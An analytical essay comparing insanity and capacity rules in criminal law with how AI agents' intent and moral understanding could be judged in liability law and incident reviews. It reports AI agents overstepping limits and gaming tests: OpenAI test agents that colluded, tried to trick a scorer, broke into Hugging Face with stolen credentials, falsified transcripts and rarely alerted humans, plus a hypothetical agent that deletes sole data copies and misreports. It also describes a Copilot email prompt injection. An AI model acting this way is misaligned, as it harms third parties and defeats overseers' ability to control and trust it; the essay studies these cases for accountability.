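Much of Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion concerns history, because a rule of criminal responsibility violates due process only if it offends a deeply rooted principle of justice. She found no such principle requiring the moral test. The medieval jurist Henry de Bracton compared a madman to an animal that lacks reason and so can't intend an injury. At John Bellingham's 1812 trial for killing Spencer Perceval, the judge told the jury that a man unable to tell right from wrong "could have no intention at all". In Kagan's reading, early judges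 often treated moral incapacity as a sign that intent was missing. It became an independent defence only with M'Naghten in 1843, and states kept trying other tests afterwards.

Kagan also denied that Kansas had abolished the insanity defence. A defendant there can present any evidence of mental illness at sentencing, including evidence that he couldn't tell right from wrong, and a judge can send him to a hospital instead of a prison. Kansas regards someone who kills intentionally as partly to blame even if he believed God had commanded it. A sentence can reflect partial blame, whereas a jury deciding on guilt must either convict or acquit. Kagan thought states should be free to revise their rules because views about mental illness and responsibility keep changing.

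Breyer read the same history differently. He argued that mens rea once meant moral blameworthiness in general, so old statements that the insane lack "intent" don't support a test based on intent in the modern sense. A lion stalks its prey intentionally but commits no crime. At Edward Arnold's 1724 trial for shooting Lord Onslow, the judge told the jury that the evidence proved a wilful shooting, but still asked them to consider whether Arnold could distinguish good from evil.

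Breyer saw no moral difference between a man who kills someone he believes is a dog and a man who kills someone because he believes a dog ordered him to. He added that people like the first man are rare, because mental illness usually changes a person's reasons for acting and seldom stops him from knowing what he is doing. A defence limited to mens rea therefore helps few of the people whom the insanity defence traditionally protected. Leniency at sentencing depends on the judge's discretion, and it doesn't remove the stigma of a conviction.

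Breyer makes the better case that missing moral understanding matters to blame, and Kansas partly concedes this by considering such understanding at sentencing. The majority decided only that the Constitution leaves the choice to the states. Four other states have rules like Kansas's, while 45 still look beyond intent in some way to decide whether the defendant was blameworthy.

But the man who obeys a dog is also wrong about a fact, since no dog has given him an order, so he isn't a pure example of missing moral understanding. A purer example would be a man with no delusions who can't see why killing matters. If some psychopaths are like this, many states would give them no defence.

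Arizona made the opposite choice from Kansas, dropping the factual half of the test and keeping the question about wrongness, which its courts interpret as illegality. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 2006, noting that a defendant who doesn't know what he is doing won't know that it is wrong either. But someone can know exactly what he is doing and not know that it is wrong. Courts that ask only about moral understanding will therefore still excuse many people who lacked intent, but they would miss a lack of moral understanding if they asked only about intent.

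### What carries over to an AI agent

As written, the Model Penal Code can't apply to an AI agent, because it defines an act as a bodily movement and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or unincorporated association. Legislators could change those definitions, but they would then have to decide which capacity rule to use.

The insanity tests fit AI agents poorly because they require a disease or defect of the mind, and an agent without moral understanding may be working as its developer designed it. The rule for children fits better, since it does not require an illness and allows for someone who has not yet acquired moral understanding.

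A legislature would also have to decide what courts should presume. The law generally presumes that adults are sane, and in California a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it. By contrast, the prosecution in New South Wales has to prove a child's moral understanding. Because researchers disagree so much about whether AI models understand right and wrong, the children's rule seems the safer starting point for judging the agent itself.

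Williams's objection is stronger for AI than for children, because a developer chooses how to train a model, while a child doesn't choose a warped upbringing. If an agent's lack of moral understanding also protected its developer, the developer would have less reason to give it that understanding. A capacity rule for AI may therefore excuse the agent, but it should never excuse the people behind it.

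Even if the law excused an AI agent, people would still be free to switch it off. When an American court acquits a killer because he couldn't tell right from wrong, it almost always commits him to a mental health facility.

### Borrowing a human's state of mind

A company has no mind apart from the people in it, so courts have long decided what a company intended or knew from what those people intended or knew. American federal courts generally treat an employee's crime as the company's if the employee committed it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The traditional English rule is narrower, because the guilty person must be senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew.

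If an AI agent does the work, there may be no such knowledge to find. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considers this problem in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). Its example, as described in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, is a company that lets an AI system write to investors without anyone checking what it sends. If the system makes false statements, no employee knows about them, and prosecutors will struggle to prove an offence that requires knowledge. The same problem arises in the storage case if the manager repeats to the customer that the records are safe, because she doesn't know that this is false.

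The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) dealt with a similar gap in contract law. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's program sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. For that argument to succeed, B2C2 had to have known about the mistake, but the programs had made the contracts without human involvement.

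The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the programmer must have known, or be treated as having known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and must have acted to take advantage of that. The court considers the programmer's knowledge from the writing of the program until the contract. B2C2's programmer had no such knowledge, so B2C2 won. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have used a more objective test. *Algorithmic Contracts* reports that he asked what would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

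Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the case concerned deterministic algorithms. These always give the same output for the same input, so the programmer's choices determine what they will do. The developer of a learning agent, however, may never have thought about anything like the customer's folder. The length of the relevant period is more useful for AI agents, because a court can consider what someone knew if they discovered that an agent was deleting files without backups and left it running.

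### Proposals for judging AI

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether the law could convict an AI system itself. They think courts could define an AI's purpose by how it behaves, for instance by whether it steers towards a result and adjusts to obstacles. This resembles the test in which researchers guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent changes course. They also connect criminal culpability with showing too little regard for interests the law protects, a standard that may demand less of an AI than full moral understanding.

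They nevertheless advise against punishing AI. Convicting a machine could distract from the people responsible and encourage claims that AI systems have rights. They prefer to adjust the criminal law for humans and expand civil liability, and they discuss naming in advance a person who must answer for a system. Their caution seems right. A law that convicted AI systems for their aims alone would resemble the Kansas rule, except that reducing the sentence for a lack of understanding would not matter to the defendant.

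In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue that AI agents lack intentions. They would hold AI to objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, or treat it as intending the foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people and companies that use it would be responsible for keeping the risk reasonable. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with an AI should not reduce the care anyone owes.

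Their premise that AI has no intentions is doubtful for systems that choose means to a goal. But their argument about care doesn't depend on it, since an objective standard works whether or not the agent has goals. The option of treating foreseeable results as intended is weaker. It would describe an agent that wiped the records to save space the same way as one that wiped them to drive the customer away. That may not matter when a court awards compensation, but it would hide a difference that matters for preventing the next incident.

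In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) focus on what an agent does before any harm occurs. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when a user tells them to. They think the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons.

An agent could follow the law without understanding why an act is wrong, just as a defendant in one of the 16 states can know that killing is illegal and think it right. Recognising illegality is probably easier to test than moral understanding, because statutes and past cases supply many of the answers. But a law-following agent would still cause harm where no law forbids it. Many laws also depend on mental states, so an agent can't reliably obey a ban on intentional deception until somebody decides what counts as intent in its case.

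### What current liability laws depend on

Most claims over harm caused by AI are likely to be civil claims for money, and recent civil laws largely avoid the question of what the AI intended or understood.

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | What the measure does | Does liability depend on the AI's mental state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | No |
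| European Union | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software | No |
| Colorado | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination claims | No |
| England and Wales | Discussion paper only | Raises possible gaps in liability | It creates no liability |

California's rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (originally bill AB 316), applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system. Its definition of AI mentions a system's "explicit or implicit objectives", but liability doesn't depend on those objectives.

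According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant was known to have used the autonomy defence successfully. In the committee's example of an attempt, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

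Business groups feared that the bill would also keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final statute addresses this by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity. Defendants cannot argue that the AI acted on its own, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

Colorado's SB 26-189 is narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers. If such a decision leads to a claim under the state's discrimination laws, courts will divide fault between the developer and the deployer. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* adds that a developer is not liable if the deployer used the tool for an unintended purpose, and that neither party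 can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discriminatory acts. The AI gets no share of the fault, although some mock jurors wanted to give it one. The start date could still slip because, LawFuel reports, a court has paused enforcement until 14 days after it rules on a request by the AI company xAI to block the law.

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), a victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. When deciding whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

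Under English law, an AI system can't be responsible for anything. Pinsent Masons reports that a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Law Commission's warning about "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for harm that an AI causes. The Commission raises legal personality for AI as a possible response but says current systems may not be advanced enough to justify it.

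### The storage case under three kinds of rule

Suppose a criminal statute punishes anyone who knowingly destroys another person's data without permission, and sets a lower penalty for doing so recklessly. If the agent logged that no backup existed and then deleted the folder, it would fit the description of knowing destruction. But it isn't a person under the statute, so prosecutors would have to consider charging the humans instead. The manager asked only for lower costs and didn't know that the records would disappear, so a charge of knowing destruction against her should fail.

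A charge of recklessness might succeed if she had given the agent access after an engineer warned her that it deleted files without checking for backups. Prosecutors would have to show that she consciously took a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that this was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The agent's log would help prove what she knew only if she or a colleague had read it. If she had used the agent to destroy the records deliberately, she would have acted purposely. The agent's lack of moral understanding wouldn't excuse her, just as a small child's doesn't excuse an adult who sends the child to steal.

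In a negligence claim, the customer would argue that the storage firm failed to take reasonable care by letting the agent delete data without approval or a backup check. Under the California statute, the firm couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted autonomously. The customer wouldn't have to show what the agent intended.

The agent's aims could still affect whether the harm counts as foreseeable. The firm could hardly call a careless deletion unforeseeable, but if the agent had planned on its own to drive away expensive customers, the firm could argue that nobody would have expected this. The customer could answer that the loss of important data was foreseeable whatever the reason for it.

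Evidence about moral understanding could also matter indirectly. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the agent followed rules but couldn't apply their purpose to new situations. The firm would have had more reason to require human approval if it knew this. If the developer kept the results from the firm, more of the fault would lie with the developer. In either case, the court would be judging what people knew about the agent's limits and wouldn't have to decide whether the agent was to blame.

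Under a strict liability rule such as the European directive, neither the agent's state of mind nor the developer's care would normally matter. The claim would usually be against the developer as manufacturer, and would depend on whether an agent that destroys the only copy of a file is as safe as people are entitled to expect. But the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for data they don't use professionally. The storage customer is a business, so it would have to rely on negligence or on its contract with the storage firm. A family that lost its photographs to the same agent could claim under the directive.

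## Can incident reviews record intent and moral understanding separately?

The storage customer could win a civil claim without anyone finding out what the agent was trying to do. Incident reviewers can't skip that question as easily, because their main job is to prevent the next harm, and the right fix depends on what the agent was trying to do and what it knew.

### Investigation without blame

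Aviation has the best-known model for such reviews. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The sole objective of these investigations is to prevent accidents and incidents. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the rule that their purpose is not "to apportion blame or liability". ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that proceedings about blame must be separate from the safety investigation. One practical reason is that a pilot who expects prosecutors to read her interview may leave things out.

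The same concern arises for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It compares them on features such as whether people can report anonymously and whether the agency that receives the reports is also a regulator.

Investigators who avoid blame still need to know what a pilot saw, believed and was trying to do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a system that aviation investigators use to classify causes at four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Unsafe acts include errors and deliberate violations of rules.

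Employers in aviation and health care often combine this approach with a "just culture", which separates error, risk-taking and recklessness. A nurse who misreads a label has made an error, and her manager should support her and fix the label. If she skips a check because everyone on the ward does, she is taking a risk she may not recognise, and needs coaching. If she knows that skipping it puts a patient in serious danger and does so anyway, she is reckless and may face discipline. European aviation law similarly protects staff who act in line with their training and experience, but not those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

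Just culture's three categories still help reviewers choose a fix, even though disciplining an AI agent may achieve nothing. But the categories are mainly about foresight, and they assume that the worker understands why patients matter. None of them covers someone who sees the danger clearly but can't understand why it is a reason not to go ahead.

### What incident databases record

The public database fields that come closest to recording an AI's intent are in Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a collection that has grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Its Causal Taxonomy has three fields:

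- "Entity" is the human or AI whose decision or action causes the risk, or "Other".
- "Intent" is "Intentional" if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, "Unintentional" if it is unexpected, and otherwise "Other".
- "Timing" is whether the risk arises before or after deployment, or "Other".

The intent seems to belong to whichever entity caused the risk, so a reviewer could enter "AI" and "Intentional". But the definition of "Intentional" doesn't distinguish intent from foresight, so a storage agent that expected to lose the records while cutting costs would get the same entry as one that wanted the customer to leave. None of the three fields covers moral understanding.

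Slattery and colleagues designed the taxonomy for risks in general, but the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also applies it to particular incidents. According to the database, Simon Mylius produced these classifications automatically. The archive's sources are mostly news articles, which rarely include an agent's logs, so the label "Intentional" is at best a summary of how journalists described the event.

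The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed another taxonomy for the same database. CSET applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. The fields in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* include "Autonomy Level", which covers how closely people supervise a system, and "Producer Test in Controlled Conditions". None of the charted fields records what a system aimed at or understood. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* divides harms into intentional and unintentional, but the intentional category covers people's actions, such as misusing an AI system or designing one to cause harm.

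A third set of fields in the AI Incident Database includes "Known AI Goal", which, despite its name, records the kind of task a system performs rather than its intent. The storage agent's entry would be the same whether it was trying to save money or drive the customer away.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to include accidental, negligent and malicious harm. They also stress that the archive holds allegations, which its editors do not independently adjudicate.

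The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible criteria to 29, of which seven are mandatory. The mandatory criteria include a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the connection between the AI system and the incident. The 29 criteria fall into eight groups, such as "Harm details", "AI model" and "Task and output". None of the groups is devoted to the state of mind of a human or an AI.

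### What reporting laws require

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The duty depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, not on anyone's intent. Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, the link can be indirect, such as when a doctor harms a patient by relying on a system's mistaken analysis.

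The Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft code of practice for these providers that calls for "a root cause analysis". Such an analysis could cover what an agent was trying to do, but Ezell and colleagues note that the EU had not explained how to conduct one.

California's SB 53 comes closer to making an AI's aims part of a legal test. It requires developers of frontier models to report several kinds of "critical safety incident", including a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. To decide whether a model used deception for that purpose, the developer has to judge what the model was trying to achieve.

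SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes some conduct by unsupervised models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Those crimes require a guilty state of mind, and the legislature did not explain what should replace that requirement for a model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered some conduct by a model that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had done it. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

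| Scheme | Status | Whose intent? | Does it cover moral understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository, Causal Taxonomy | In voluntary use | The human or AI that caused the risk | No |
| CSET taxonomy | Annotation ended in June 2024 | People's, in CSET's later report on mechanisms | Not in the charted fields |
| OECD framework | Voluntary, published in 2025 | No group of criteria for intent | No group of criteria for it |
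| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Original start date of 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules | Nobody's | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The model's, in cases of deception | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The model's, by comparison with human crimes, in the version passed in June 2025 | No |

### What reviewers of an agent incident need

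*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still "nascent in AI safety". Ezell and colleagues offer one of the more detailed proposals. They divide causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as unclear instructions or tools with too much access; and cognitive errors. They then list the evidence reviewers need to tell these apart:

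- **Activity logs** contain the instructions, the information the agent received, its written reasoning and its actions.
- **System documentation and access** include the exact version of the model, recent changes to it, and, in serious cases, the means to run it again.
- **Tool records** cover what each tool allowed the agent to do, what the agent tried to do with it, and what the tool returned.

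In the storage case, tool logs would show whether the agent searched for a backup and what it found. They would also contain the file list it used when it told the manager that the records were safe. Reviewers have to act quickly because many companies delete logs after a fixed period. Anthropic's default in 2025 was 30 days.

Ezell and colleagues group cognitive errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They use these as categories of observable failure and don't assume that an agent has a human-like mind. They use "understanding" to mean grasping what information means for the task, not why an act is wrong. The closest item on their list to moral understanding is a decision-making error in which an agent misjudges which actions are legal.

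One example shows why a separate entry would help. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential information. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the email's commands as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Improving Copilot's detection of malicious commands would fix the problem only if it had failed to recognise them.

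### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden "flag". Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

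The fullest published account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, had shared messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

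Most of the agents aimed to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. METR analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. Many had more than one motive.

The agents intended the intrusion because they chose it as their means, though they apparently did not break in to harm Hugging Face. They also mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

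The evidence of what the agents foresaw comes from individual transcripts. One agent realised that its access would let it restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It avoided doing so because of the ethical risk but kept using stolen credentials. This agent evidently foresaw a specific harm. Another wrote "Could be risky. Yet goal solution", which is harder to interpret because it may have meant a risk to Hugging Face or to its own task.

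METR found strong evidence that agents often knew they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Some agents questioned the ethics of the attack, but this rarely changed what they did. One noted that the attack was out of scope but went ahead, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". None tried to alert a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it.

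Knowing that an act is outside a task's scope is only knowledge of a rule, but some agents seem to have understood more than that. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. METR thinks this agent probably also took part in the attack. It could apply an ethical concept to a new proposal but did not apply it to most of what was happening around it.

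OpenAI describes a more revealing exchange. An agent paused because it thought it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Unlike the three-year-olds who still condemn hitting when a teacher allows it, this agent dropped its objection when a peer with no authority over Hugging Face gave permission. This is evidence that it did not understand, or at least did not act on, the reason the intrusion was wrong.

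These differences make it misleading to record a single state of mind for "the AI". Even copies of the same model, given similar tasks, made different decisions.

The evidence is also limited because stated reasoning may not be the real reasoning. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts because there was too much text for people to read. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident, and METR acknowledges that it would have had trouble telling whether that model's analysis was deceptive. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, mostly to experiment with fooling the scorer.

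California's wording about deception "against the frontier developer" would be hard to apply here. METR found that agents worked hard to fool the scorer and often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but rarely tried to deceive humans. Whether this fits California's wording depends partly on whether deceiving a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer.

### A record for the storage case

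A review of the storage incident could answer these questions separately in a short record. The table is an illustration, and all its findings and numbers are invented.

| Question | Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal:** why did the agent delete the folder? | To cut the storage bill | It left the folder alone in 46 of 50 reruns in which the bill had already fallen | High |
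| **Foresight:** did it expect the customer to lose the records? | Yes | A backup search returned nothing, and the agent then wrote that no other copy existed | High |
| **Recognition of wrongness:** did it grasp why the deletion was wrong? | Not determined | It explained the wrong correctly afterward, but in reruns it deleted needed records almost as often as discarded ones | Low |
| **Goal of the false report:** did it mean to mislead the manager? | Probably not | It had used an old file list, and told the truth in 43 of 50 reruns with a current one | Moderate |

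The evidence about recognition is mixed. The agent's explanation shows that it knows what people would consider wrong, but the reruns suggest that this knowledge had little effect on what it did. A reviewer limited to "yes" or "no" would have to leave out one of these findings, so the form should also allow "not determined".

The record is useful even with that entry unresolved. The agent knew there was no backup, so a warning that none exists would probably not stop it. The firm should block deletions of sole copies or require a person's approval. The false report needs a different fix, such as making the agent refresh its file list before answering questions.

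### Speculation

One objection to such a record is that reviewers will guess. Early coverage of the Hugging Face incident supports this objection. Fortune (2026) reported, under the heading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking", that the models "were not explicitly hacking" and may not have thought of their work as cheating. A Hugging Face employee had said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". The employee was describing the agent's goal, but Fortune's heading turned the remark into a claim about what the agent knew. The transcripts later showed that many agents knew they were attacking a company they had no permission to access.

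Scientific American quoted the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He was right that the agent was pursuing its assigned test, but the agents' notes show that many knew they had gone beyond what they were asked to do.

Separate entries for intent and moral understanding would have made it harder to infer "no knowledge of hacking" from "no wish to cause damage". Leaving both out of the record wouldn't have prevented these mistakes, because journalists and companies will describe an agent's motives anyway. Only reviewers who have the logs should fill in these entries. A public database that relies on news reports should leave them blank or attribute each claim to whoever made it.

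### Whether the record protects the company

A more serious objection is that studying an agent's mind distracts from what the company did. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that an investigation that starts from the model's behaviour risks "building the company’s defense for it". They deny that a model's outputs reflect any intent or knowledge of its own, and trace those outputs to people's decisions.

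Their timeline of those decisions reflects badly on OpenAI. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents on 26 May 2026. A monitoring alert followed on 27 June, and staff advised that the test could continue. After a more serious compromise of internal systems on 5 July, OpenAI applied partial fixes and resumed testing two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face came within a week. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July but found one version still running on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning.

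OpenAI replies that the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about the improvised message board or realize that the agents' communication was significant. It acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some early signs and that it ran the tests without safeguards it uses in its public products.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far in denying that models have any intent, because there is evidence that models choose means to a goal. But they are right that an agent's intent does not explain why the company gave it the opportunity to act on it. A review should therefore record human decisions first: who set the task, who removed a safeguard, who saw each warning, and who allowed the work to continue.

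Evidence about an agent's reasoning can also strengthen the case against a company. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. The agents had written down what they were doing, but nobody was reading it. Reviewers who ignored that written reasoning would miss one of the clearest findings about what OpenAI could have known.

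The scope of METR's review gives Nguyen and colleagues better support. OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at a short period in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher, lists what the agreement left out, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. So the public received an independent account of the agents' reasoning, but only OpenAI's account of many of the company's decisions.

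### Outside assessors

Outsiders need access to the evidence to fill in such a record. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. Researchers would need to run the models to carry out the tests in the storage record, because they can't tell from logs alone what an agent would have done if the bill had already fallen.

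Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since expanded outsiders' access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

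Assessors already inside a company can ask it to preserve logs before they expire, and can compare an agent's behaviour in an incident with its behaviour on ordinary days. They may also hear about near misses that never reach the press. But they depend on the company's cooperation. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions.

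Aviation investigators rely less on goodwill. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that, under Annex 13, a country whose citizens were involved in an accident can appoint an expert who is entitled to visit the scene, see the factual information released by the investigating state and receive the final report. An AI company's assessors have only the access the company agreed to give them. If their agreement covers the agent's behaviour but not the managers' decisions, they could complete every row of the storage record and still not know who had ignored a warning.
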